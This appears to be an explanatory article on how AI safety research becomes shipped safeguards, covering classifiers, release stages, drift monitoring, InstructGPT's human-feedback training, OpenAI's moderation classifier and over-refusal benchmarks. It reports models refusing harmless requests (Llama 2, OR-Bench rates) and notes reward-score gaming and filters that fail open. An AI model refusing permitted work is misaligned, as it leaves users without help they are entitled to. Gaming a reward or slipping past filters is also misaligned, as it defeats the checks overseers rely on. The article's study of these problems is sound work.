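# How AI safety research becomes part of a shipped product

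## What a product team asks of a safety method

AI safety research produces methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Only some of these methods become safeguards in chatbots, coding assistants and the interfaces through which businesses pay to use a developer's model. A safeguard is any measure in a shipped AI product that prevents or limits harm, whether the developer trained it into the model or built it around the model. A method usually has to change before it ships, because a product team needs things from it that a research team does not.

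A research result is typically a score on a fixed test set. Researchers collect, say, a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, run the method on all of them and count the errors. A product feature has to judge every request, in any language and at any length, often within a second, and each mistake affects a real person. Harmful requests may make up half of a test set but only one in a hundred thousand live requests, and this difference causes much of the difficulty of shipping a safeguard.

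Developers can use four kinds of safety method. They can train the model itself to refuse or redirect harmful requests. They can screen requests, responses or both with a classifier, a model that scores how likely text is to be harmful. They can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) instead of the text itself. Or they can limit what the system can do, for instance by making a coding agent ask before it deletes a file, or by opening a risky feature only to vetted customers.

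Most products combine several safety methods. OpenAI, in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), described training and classifiers as separate layers of one defence. Its reasoning models learn the company's safety policies during training, and classifiers then check inputs and outputs independently. Changing trained behaviour requires retraining the model, whereas a team can replace a classifier without retraining. A limit on what the system can do holds even when every detector misses an attack, but it also takes the ability away from users who would have used it harmlessly.

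### The requirements

If a psychiatrist dictates that a patient denies suicidal thoughts and the transcription service blocks the note because it contains words associated with self-harm, the block is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard flags, while the flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags. When a model or safeguard refuses a harmless request, the error is usually called over-refusal. A team needs a ceiling on the false positive rate early, because almost all users are exposed to this error and hardly any visibly benefit from correct refusals.

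The delay a safety check adds depends on when it runs relative to the model. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, explains in its documentation that a check after the model adds its full running time to the wait. A check that runs at the same time as the model delays the answer only if it takes longer than the model does. A check before the model can save time on a blocked request, because the model never runs.

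The compute for a safety check costs money on every request, including harmless ones. OpenAI uses an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content violates it. OpenAI says this reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches before October 2025. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to the reasoning model. Engineers call this a cascade.

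Chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a safeguard has to judge incomplete text, which a test set of finished answers doesn't cover. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the default in Amazon's cloud service, which holds back each portion of the answer until a scan finishes. This adds some delay but makes the filtering more accurate. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, 2024 documentation for the company's Azure cloud, describes an option for approved customers that showed text immediately and filtered it afterward. The signal to stop could come up to about 1,000 characters after the offending passage, by which time the user could have seen a long paragraph of harmful text. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a manual for software that sits between applications and models, notes that smaller portions let a filter stop an answer sooner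 but require more calls to the filter.

Long inputs and unfamiliar languages take a classifier outside the conditions it was tested in. A filter with a maximum input length has to split a long document and may miss meaning that emerges only across the pieces. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages and warned that quality in others might vary. Filters can also perform worse in a supported language than in English. In a Microsoft forum post, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reported that wrongful blocks were much more frequent in French, though this is one user's experience and not a measurement.

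Privacy rules determine what data a team may keep. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that the company does not store prompts or answers for filtering, and does not use them to improve the filter without consent. Customers with confidential data want this promise, but it leaves the filter's developers with fewer real examples of what the filter wrongly blocked or let through.

Then the person on the other side needs to understand what happened. When Azure's filter blocks a prompt, the calling program receives an error code and a sentence such as "The response was filtered", and Microsoft leaves it to the application's developer to turn this into something a user can act on. A developer who forgets will show the user a crash. (In the 2024 version of the service, the customer also paid for the blocked request.)

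Every safeguard needs an owner, because it can break without anyone at the company changing it. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. MagicSchool uses language models to judge its products' answers. When a vendor upgraded one of these models, the share of answers that passed the factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11%. The answers had not got worse, but someone had to take the time to establish that.

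Finally, a team has to decide what happens when the safeguard is down. The product can block everything until the check works again ("fail closed") or let everything through unchecked ("fail open"). Azure's filter fails open. If it is unavailable or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and Microsoft advises developers to check the response for an error message showing that this happened. Failing open is probably the right choice for a writing assistant, but in a system that could help someone make a weapon, it would give an attacker a reason to overload the filter.

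### Requirements before the model: a school platform

Not every team writes such a list before building, but Niknazar, Haley and colleagues (2024) did for a classifier on an American school platform. *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production* describes their work and gives unusually concrete numbers. The platform offered tutoring chatbots, lesson planning and question generation. Nearly all of these services had to send their inputs and outputs through the same classifier, often several times for one user action, so it handled far more traffic than any single product.

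The classifier had to accept chat messages, lesson transcripts, uploaded documents and passages from a database, up to 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Longer texts were cut into chunks. It had to return an overall verdict of appropriate or inappropriate, plus scores on attributes such as violence, drugs and religion. For the most common use, half of all answers had to come back within one second at 50 queries a second. For inputs of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, the limit was three seconds. The service had to be available 99.99% of the time, and at most one request in 10,000 could end in an error. Load across the whole platform could reach tens of thousands of queries a second, with sharp peaks at certain hours of the school day. The team also had to comply with two federal laws, FERPA on student records and COPPA on children's data online.

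These targets then shaped the model. A language model writes its output one token at a time, so a shorter output arrives sooner. The team replaced the readable list of scores with a compact code that leaves out every attribute with a score of zero, aimed to keep the output below 20 tokens, and cut the instructions to the model from 397 tokens to 100. After these changes, the classifier caught 74.2% of inappropriate texts, down from 80.8%, and wrongly flagged 6.4% of appropriate ones, down from 7.6%. Niknazar and colleagues called the loss modest and shipped the faster version.

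These percentages call for caution because they seem to come from a test set of only about 300 items. All of them correspond to whole numbers out of 120 inappropriate and 172 appropriate texts, so the drop in detection would amount to eight texts. The requirements set numerical targets for delay, availability and failed requests, but not for wrong verdicts. A service could meet the target of one failed request in 10,000 and still wrongly flag one in sixteen harmless texts.

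### Rare harm and false alarms

Whether a false positive rate is low enough depends on how rare the harm is. The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those, which makes 950. The other 99,999,000 exchanges are harmless, and the classifier flags a share *f* of them by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful:

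precision = 950 / (950 + 99,999,000 × *f*)

| False positive rate (*f*) | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 380,000 | about 0.25% |
| 0.05% | about 50,000 | about 1.9% |

Both rates are similar to those that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported for successive versions of its jailbreak classifier in 2025 and January 2026. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The rates are excellent by the standards of a research paper, but even at the lower one, 98 of every 100 flagged exchanges are harmless. Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges would raise precision at the higher rate only from 0.25% to 0.26%. For about half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.001%.

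How bad this is depends on what the product does with a flag. If a flag blocks one answer, a rate of 0.38% means that about one harmless exchange in 260 fails, which users may put up with. If flags go to human reviewers who can each handle 200 cases a day, the company needs 1,900 reviewers. If a flag closes an account, neither rate is acceptable.

MagicSchool uses language-model judges to check for 21 kinds of failure, from mishandled crises to excessive praise. The judges do not block anything, and a separate system handles real-time moderation. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change. Over six months, the judges produced 140,000 failure verdicts in 2.5 million evaluations. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model re-examine all 140,000 verdicts, and it failed to confirm 94% of them.

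The team then changed three things. It chose the judge model separately for each kind of failure. It rewrote the instructions so that doubtful cases pass. The old rule on flattery, for example, flagged any three phrases of praise in a short span, even when the answer also corrected the student's work. Finally, for most kinds of failure, it ran the same judge up to five times and raised a flag only if every run returned a fail. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88. Confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43, so per-flag precision went from 0.6% to 49%. To check that the judges could still detect failures, the team also wrote 570 blatant ones, and the new set-up caught all of them.

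This is good evidence that retuning can make a failing review queue usable, but much weaker evidence about safety filters. Thirty of the 43 confirmed flags concerned cut-off or malformed answers rather than dangerous ones. The team tuned its judges on the same benchmark that produced the final figures, and it audited the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The benchmark consists of constructed edge cases, so the 49% would not hold on live traffic, where failures are rarer. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that the unanimity rule would be wrong for a front-line filter, since a single lenient run lets a case through.

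### The stages of release

Companies usually introduce a safeguard in steps, each exposing more people to it. The typical sequence is offline tests, staff use, shadow deployment, canary release, A/B test, general release and monitoring, though the order varies and teams skip steps.

Offline tests run the safeguard on stored examples before any user meets it. They often serve as a launch gate, a test or approval that a release must pass. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change, and shows what they can catch. Adding seemingly harmless general-purpose rules to a small open model's prompt cut its passes on a test of answering from documents from 26 out of 30 to 9. But offline tests find only the failures that somebody thought to include. Sets of this size are also far too small to measure the rates in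 the illustration above. If a classifier makes no mistake on 200 harmless requests, its true false positive rate could still be about 1.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05% takes around 6,000 harmless requests without a single false flag.

Next, employees use the new version in their daily work and notice confusing messages, absurd refusals and broken screens within days. But they are a poor sample of other users because they are few, know the product well, and are seldom in distress or trying to break it. A limited pilot with outsiders helps somewhat. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* describes an education department that tried out a filtered chatbot with nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers in eight secondary schools. A group of that size will find awkward refusals of homework questions, but its chats will most likely not include a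 one-in-100,000 event unless the students write a great deal.

Shadow deployment means running the safeguard on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Some vendors offer this as a setting. Azure has had an "annotate only" mode for approved customers, and agentgateway, software that routes requests to models, has an "audit" mode that records the verdict and forwards the content unchanged. The team learns the real flag rate and computing load, and can estimate precision by reading a sample of flags. It does not learn what the safeguard missed. In the illustration, the safeguard misses 50 harmful exchanges a day among more than 99 million unflagged ones, about one in two million, and no sample small enough to review would find them. Because the safeguard doesn't act on its decisions, the team also can't see whether it would frustrate users or how attackers would adapt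 to it.

A canary release turns the change on for a small share of users, with a way to turn it off. The safeguard now blocks real exchanges, and the team can see complaints, crashes and delays while a rollback (restoring the earlier version) is still easy. At 1% of traffic, however, the illustrative chatbot's canary would include ten harmful exchanges a day, too few to estimate the catch rate well. An A/B test gives two random groups different versions and compares the results. It is the best tool for measuring how a safeguard affects ordinary users, such as whether they rephrase more or leave sooner, because chance alone decides who gets which version. Like a canary release, it yields too little data on rare harm, and an attacker can open accounts until one lands in the weaker group.

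At general release, a safeguard has to handle every language, every kind of customer and determined attackers all at once for the first time. OpenAI says it often starts new models with stricter policies and more checking, then adjusts as it learns what the risks in use are. Harmless users therefore get extra refusals while those risks are still uncertain.

Traffic keeps changing after release, so a classifier that worked well at launch may become less accurate. Counting blocks won't reveal new kinds of harm that the classifier lets through. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proposes monitoring the classifier's activations instead. The method uses two probes, one for cases the classifier called safe and one for cases it called unsafe, to estimate how likely each verdict is to contradict the operator's policy. If the level of probably-wrong verdicts stays above normal,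 an alarm alerts the operator, who has a few hundred recent items labelled and uses them to update the probes. The operator retrains the classifier only as a last resort.

The test used Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier from Meta, and introduced drift by mixing in categories of harm that the probes had never seen. The alarm went off in all 100 runs with drift and in 14 of 90 runs without it. In 79 of 100 episodes, the update met the required standard without retraining the classifier, with a median of 600 labelled items per episode. The update raised the share of harm caught in only 44 of those 79, so "repaired" overstates the result for some of them. The drift was simulated, and all the material was in English and limited to single exchanges.

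At the median first alarm, the new kind of harm already made up 11.5% of incoming traffic. A method with that sensitivity can detect a flood of attacks on a small service, but one harmful exchange in 100,000 would be too rare to trigger an alarm. Harms that build up slowly can also escape detection. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row and treated each earlier one as part of normal traffic, two of the later campaigns set off no alarm. Without an alarm, the procedure collects no labels that could reveal the miss.

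## Fairness tools, human feedback and the first moderation service (2018–2022)

A staged release can start only once a product team wants the safeguard. In the late 2010s, much of the research available to these teams was about fairness in machine learning, which concerns systems that work worse for some groups of people than for others, such as a speech recogniser that misunderstands one accent more often. Researchers had proposed many statistical definitions of fairness and algorithms for correcting models that violated them, and some had begun to bundle these into toolkits. Interviews with people inside companies suggest why much of this work did not transfer directly to products.

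### Tools that did not fit the data

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 people in the industry. The teams made products such as chatbots, search engines, image captioning and tutoring software. In the main round of interviews, the researchers went through each stage of a team's work, asked about real incidents, and asked what the interviewee would have asked an all-knowing oracle at that moment. They sought out teams whose products had drawn bad press, so the sample probably leans toward people who already cared about fairness.

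Most fairness algorithms adjusted the model and treated the training data as fixed, but product teams usually tried changing the data first. Collecting more training data was the most common remedy, used by 73% of the roughly 56 survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem.

Auditing methods typically required each individual's gender or race, but many teams had this data only for a region or a school, if at all. School policies and federal law generally bar companies from collecting this data about American schoolchildren. A team with figures for a whole school still couldn't tell whether only the gifted or only the remedial pupils used its product. A team working on automated hiring built a classifier that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but found it buggy and decided not to use it.

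The research measures were also a poor match for many products. They mostly concerned decisions that allocate something scarce, such as a job, whereas an image captioner that labels female doctors as nurses does a different kind of harm. One team with this problem solved it without a fairness algorithm, by replacing "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional".

Fixes could also make the product worse. A developer of captioning software described changes that improved the team's measurements, but users noticed the changes and disliked them. A search team tried to vary the pictures for the query "CEO", which returned mostly white men, and learned from user studies that many people saw this as manipulating the results.

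Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none. Even with a tool that suited their data, teams would have needed someone with the time and authority to use it.

### Responsibility without authority

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. All worked at least partly on "responsible AI", the industry's term for efforts on fairness, accountability and related harms, and their work directly affected products. Fourteen did this work alone. Eleven volunteered for it on top of their official jobs.

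The interviewees' organisations mostly acted in response to bad publicity or legal pressure. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. Companies judged responsible-AI work by the same measures as everything else, such as clicks, new users and revenue, which rarely reflect prevented harms. Some practitioners therefore argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards.

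Rakova and colleagues also presented early findings at a workshop, where 13 groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to have the power to stop a system. They wanted that decision to be final, even if there were other reasons to launch.

The ethics staff interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) rarely had anything like that power. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, of whom 21 worked on responsible AI. Many others declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Most product teams showed the interviewees goodwill, but product managers controlled the schedule and resources, and recommendations that threatened a launch date met resistance. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when there was little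 time left to change anything. When ethics staff offered them a fairness toolkit, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

An intern at a company whose business depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a feature alone would cost more money than slowing it down. He recalled seeing none while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. The reorganisations broke up the personal contacts that staff without formal authority depended on to get anything done. Another interviewee had started his company's ethics work and then left. He expected to have to tell teams to stop a launch, and he had neither the seniority nor the protection to do so.

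Some staff adapted by avoiding the word "ethics". One woman who had worked at several companies told product teams that she was there to help them "make a better product", since everyone could support that. A few interviewees described a mandatory impact assessment at the start of development, with committee approval for sensitive uses. Such arrangements were rare, but the interviewees who described them usually liked them, and others pointed to privacy and security reviews as models. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

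All three studies relied on what people said about their own workplaces and recruited partly through referrals. Most participants were sympathetic to the work, so the managers who turned proposals down are largely missing. The studies are good evidence of what the obstacles were, but they didn't count how often proposals shipped anyway.

### InstructGPT

Two OpenAI projects published in 2022 avoided many of these obstacles. The researchers worked at the company that owned the model, and they could train on prompts from its customers.

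OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that other companies' programs could use. This language model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It had learned to predict the next token of internet text and often failed to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow instructions better, using a method that earlier researchers had applied to simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

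In the first stage of training, about 40 contractors wrote the answers they thought a model should give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from the contractors and others from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's test page, where the company repeatedly notified them that it might train on their data.

Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking is easier than writing, and it yields a lot of data, because nine answers make 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model with 6 billion parameters that gives any answer a score *r*. Its training minimised

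loss = −average of log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) )

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the answer that the contractor preferred and *y*₂ the one ranked lower. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, so a lead of one point means that the reward model expects people to prefer *y*₁ about 73% of the time.

Finally, the language model practised against the reward model. It wrote answers to some 31,000 different customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximised

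objective = average of [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ) ] + γ × average of [ log π(*z*) ]

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model after training on the demonstrations. The first average is over customer prompts and π's answers to them, and the second is over passages *z* from the text that OpenAI originally used to train GPT-3.

The term with β is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A reward model only approximates what people like, so a language model trained only to raise its score can produce answers that score well but read badly. The penalty grows as the new model becomes more likely than the starting model to write a given answer. OpenAI set β to 0.02. At that setting, a 200-token answer in which every token has become 30% more likely loses about one point, which would cancel the one-point lead in the example above. People rated the answers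 poorly when β was 0 or 2, and highest when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

### The alignment tax

Even with the penalty, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests after training on customer prompts. Researchers call this loss of ability an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues considered it a threat to adoption, because customers who need the lost ability have a reason to choose the model without the safety training.

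The term with γ addresses this by making the model keep predicting ordinary text while it learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used eight times as many passages from the original training text as practice answers and set γ to 27.8. The table compares the largest models on tests whose prompts included a few worked examples, and higher scores are better on every test.

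| Test | GPT-3 | Trained without the γ term | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Performance recovered much less when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained without the γ term scored 13.1, and the model trained with it scored 15.2. A model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, so much of the drop from GPT-3's score may have happened before reinforcement learning began.

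Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, a stronger drift penalty, on their smallest model. Even with β at 100 times its usual value, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customer prompts. It does not directly train the model to keep abilities that those prompts seldom use, whereas the γ term trains it on a broad sample of text.

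### Why it was easy to ship

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the models were the same size, contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written introduction to help it follow instructions. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

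The judges were paid contractors following OpenAI's guidelines, though, not the customers who had written the prompts, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences, so the result does not depend on one set of people. The result also held for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its API in January 2022. For a product team, the method had hardly any drawbacks. It added no separate run-time check that would delay answers. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Each answer would also cost less if a smaller model was good enough for customers. The improvement was visible in nearly every exchange.

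InstructGPT was also safer than GPT-3 for some kinds of harm, but not all. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

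These results are now history. OpenAI has retired both GPT-3 and the InstructGPT models and now offers reasoning models trained on its safety policies.

### A moderation service trained on live traffic

A model that follows harmful instructions needs a separate safeguard. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a service that developers could call to check text. The paper is largely about deciding what counts as harmful, getting people to label it consistently and finding enough examples.

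OpenAI defined five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divided some of these by severity, and the classifier scored the three most serious kinds separately: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The definitions also listed acceptable content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to criticise it. According to Markov and colleagues, subdividing the categories reduced disagreement among labellers. They also warned that no set of categories suits every use. Their definitions counted "I will kill you" as violence, for example, although a novelist might reasonably want to write it.

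Vague instructions made labellers fall back on their own judgement, and the inconsistent labels made the classifier less reliable. OpenAI held regular sessions on disputed cases and added examples to the instructions. It also had to change how it audited the labels, because overall accuracy could hide poor labelling in rare categories. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of sampled prompts, so a labeller who marked everything as harmless would have been right 99.96% of the time in that category. For each category, auditors instead checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful, to find false alarms, and ten that the classifier had scored as probably harmful, to find misses.

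To find remaining labelling errors, OpenAI split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Staff audited a sample of the cases where the model's prediction didn't match the label. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, labellers redid all the mismatched cases.

Harmful examples were rare, which made them expensive to collect. Hateful threats, for instance, appeared in 0.017% of sampled prompts, so finding 1,000 at random would have meant labelling nearly six million. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next. It scored a large random sample of live traffic, with personal information masked, and selected three groups of texts for labelling. Some were chosen at random to keep the data representative, and others because their high scores meant they were probably harmful.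 The rest had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a label would improve it most. After each round, OpenAI used the improved classifier to select the next batch.

Markov and colleagues reported that this method found up to 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling and improved performance in rare categories up to tenfold. Both figures are best cases from the company's own tests. If the factor of 22 applied to hateful threats, the number of labels needed would fall from six million to about 270,000.

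Active learning needs an initial classifier, and some categories had no suitable public data to train one, so OpenAI had GPT-3 write examples for people to label. Artificial text also helped with a problem familiar from fairness research. Early versions of the classifier classified the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team added 69,000 constructed sentences that paired the same negative descriptions with groups of people and with objects such as a black blanket, so that neither the description nor the group would trigger a flag by itself. The classifier's score for detecting hate (area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.417 to 0.551. But performance fell when the team added a large amount of artificial text without checking its labels.

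Public research data had a similar weakness. Models trained on it did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, because public examples were usually short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, while customers sent much longer prompts that often contained worked examples. The team therefore trained a small extra component to tell public text from live text using the classifier's internal features, while training the classifier to produce features that made this difficult. The classifier then had to rely on signs of harm that both kinds of text share. This improved results on live traffic, but Markov and colleagues still cautioned that academic data can hurt performance once a team has enough properly labelled examples of its own.

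Because the approach relies on live traffic, not every company can copy it. Microsoft, for example, has promised not to store prompts for filtering, which would rule out much of this pipeline. OpenAI has since moved to newer classifiers, and in some areas it adds Safety Reasoner, the policy-reading model described earlier.

### Whether a better product explains adoption

InstructGPT is the best case for the theory that safety methods ship when they also improve the product. The moderation service fits less well because it did not improve the model's answers. Markov and colleagues wrote that model providers want such a system for assurance that their models do not produce forbidden content, and that some customers need it to control content for sensitive uses such as education or to protect their brand. These benefits count as product improvements only if the term covers anything a paying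 customer might want, in which case the theory excludes very little.

Fairness work poses the opposite problem for the theory, because some of it stalled even though it would have made products better. Customers complained to one team in Holstein's study that its captioning software misidentified major celebrities from certain countries. Fixing this would clearly have improved the product, but nobody on the team knew what all of these celebrities looked like. A trust-and-safety worker told Ali and colleagues that product teams often feared his suggestions would reduce accuracy, though he had not seen this happen. A real benefit was apparently not enough if the team could not see it in the metrics managers used to judge its work.

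OpenAI's researchers also had the model, real customer prompts and money for labelling, whereas many fairness staff had to ask another team for all of these. We can't separate the effect of this access from that of a better product using two successful projects at one company. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a method ships easily when it improves measures the product team already uses and the team has the data to apply it. Without those conditions, it usually needs a push from customers, regulators, the press or a manager with the power to delay a launch.

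OpenAI did not train InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests, which is consistent with this. Contractors producing the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, although OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues knew that the same method could teach a model to refuse, but they left this to later work, which became the refusal training of 2023 and after. Their stated reasons were practical rather than commercial: whether an answer is harmful depends on where it will appear, so different applications would need different refusals, and a model might overgeneralize and refuse innocuous requests.

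## Refusals, image generation and watermarks (2023–2024)

By 2023, examples of the over-refusal that Ouyang and colleagues had feared were easy to find. Llama 2, an openly available chat model Meta released in July 2023, answered the question "Where can I buy a can of coke?" with a warning about illegal substances. Developers had large collections of harmful prompts to test whether a model was safe enough, but hardly any comparable collections of harmless ones. A model that became more cautious therefore scored better on safety tests, and its refusals of harmless requests didn't appear in the results.

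### Counting wrong refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 of each of ten kinds, that use words also found in unsafe requests. Some use figures of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Others ask how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, what armed robbery is, or what James Bond's social security number is. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, so the researchers added 200 unsafe questions by changing as few words as possible in the safe ones. For example, they changed "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, to "kill a person".

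The researchers read every answer themselves. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with helping, for example by lecturing the user about killing and then suggesting ways to pass the time. They also tested two models with and without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Partly refused |
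|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, without a system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Llama 2 with its original prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a video game, even though it usually recognised the context. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting too strongly to particular words. Mistral 7B without a safety prompt, by contrast, complied with even the most unsafe questions. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions, and most of its errors on safe ones concerned private details of fictional characters.

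Meta removed the Llama 2 system prompt after an early version of this study and other criticism. Removing the prompt required no retraining and cut full refusals by more than half, but the model still refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers.

XSTest soon became too easy. Llama 3, released in 2024, answered nearly all of its 250 safe questions. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated the writing of harder ones. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, generate 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one into five prompts that sound risky but are harmless. Three other models then judged the rewritten prompts, and those rated safe by at least two entered the test. Another unrestricted model answered each rejected prompt, which could still enter if the judges rated the answer safe.

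This produced 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 that several leading models had refused made up a harder subset, and 600 harmful prompts served to detect models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models. The table shows how often some of them refused prompts in the harder subset.

| Model family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 99.8% (Claude 2.1) | 43.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
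| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 96.0% (Llama 2) | 3.0% (Llama 3.1) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% (March 2023) | 12.7% (January 2024) |
| Gemini Pro | 9.7% (Gemini 1.0) | 88.0% (Gemini 1.5) |

These rates are useful for comparing models but are a poor measure of how often ordinary users were refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set, but even that set consists entirely of prompts written to provoke refusals. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts yield very few refusals.

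Some of the refusals may also have been right. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts their judges considered harmless, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, could be harmful. Models presumably refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so harmful prompts could make up a larger share of the hard subset, which selects for refusals.

Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order). Part of the improvement in GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore came with weaker refusal of harmful prompts, and the January 2024 version refused only 62% of them. The balance between the two kinds of refusal varied by model. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for answers that were both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts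 and 55% more harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the figures were about 20% and 10%, so the same instruction could be worth adding to one product but not to another.

These scores are now historical, since the newest models compared are from 2024. XSTest and OR-Bench can still reveal a sudden increase in refusals between two versions of a model, but a good result on them is weak evidence that a model in 2026 rarely refuses harmless requests. Companies now do some of this measurement internally. Meta already used private data instead of XSTest for Llama 3, and outsiders can't easily check the false positive rates that Anthropic reported for its jailbreak classifiers in 2025 and 2026. Cui and colleagues also point out that a model can often respond helpfully without giving the harmful part of an answer, an idea behind OpenAI's later safe-completion training.

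### Putting the rules into the reward

Over-refusal partly came from the way people labelled training data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two labelling problems at OpenAI. When ranking answers about self-harm, some annotators preferred those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. In the second case, a model trained on human safety labels refused every harmless request in the team's evaluation. The annotators had provided too few examples that ranked such refusals low, so the reward model never learned to penalise them.

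Correcting this with human feedback means collecting more labels. Mu and colleagues instead wrote the desired behaviour as rules and had a language model apply them during training. They started from a policy that assigns a type of response to each kind of request. The model should decline some requests with a brief apology. If a user asks about self-harm methods, it should decline but acknowledge the user's emotional state. It should comply with harmless requests, including borderline ones such as classifying hateful text.

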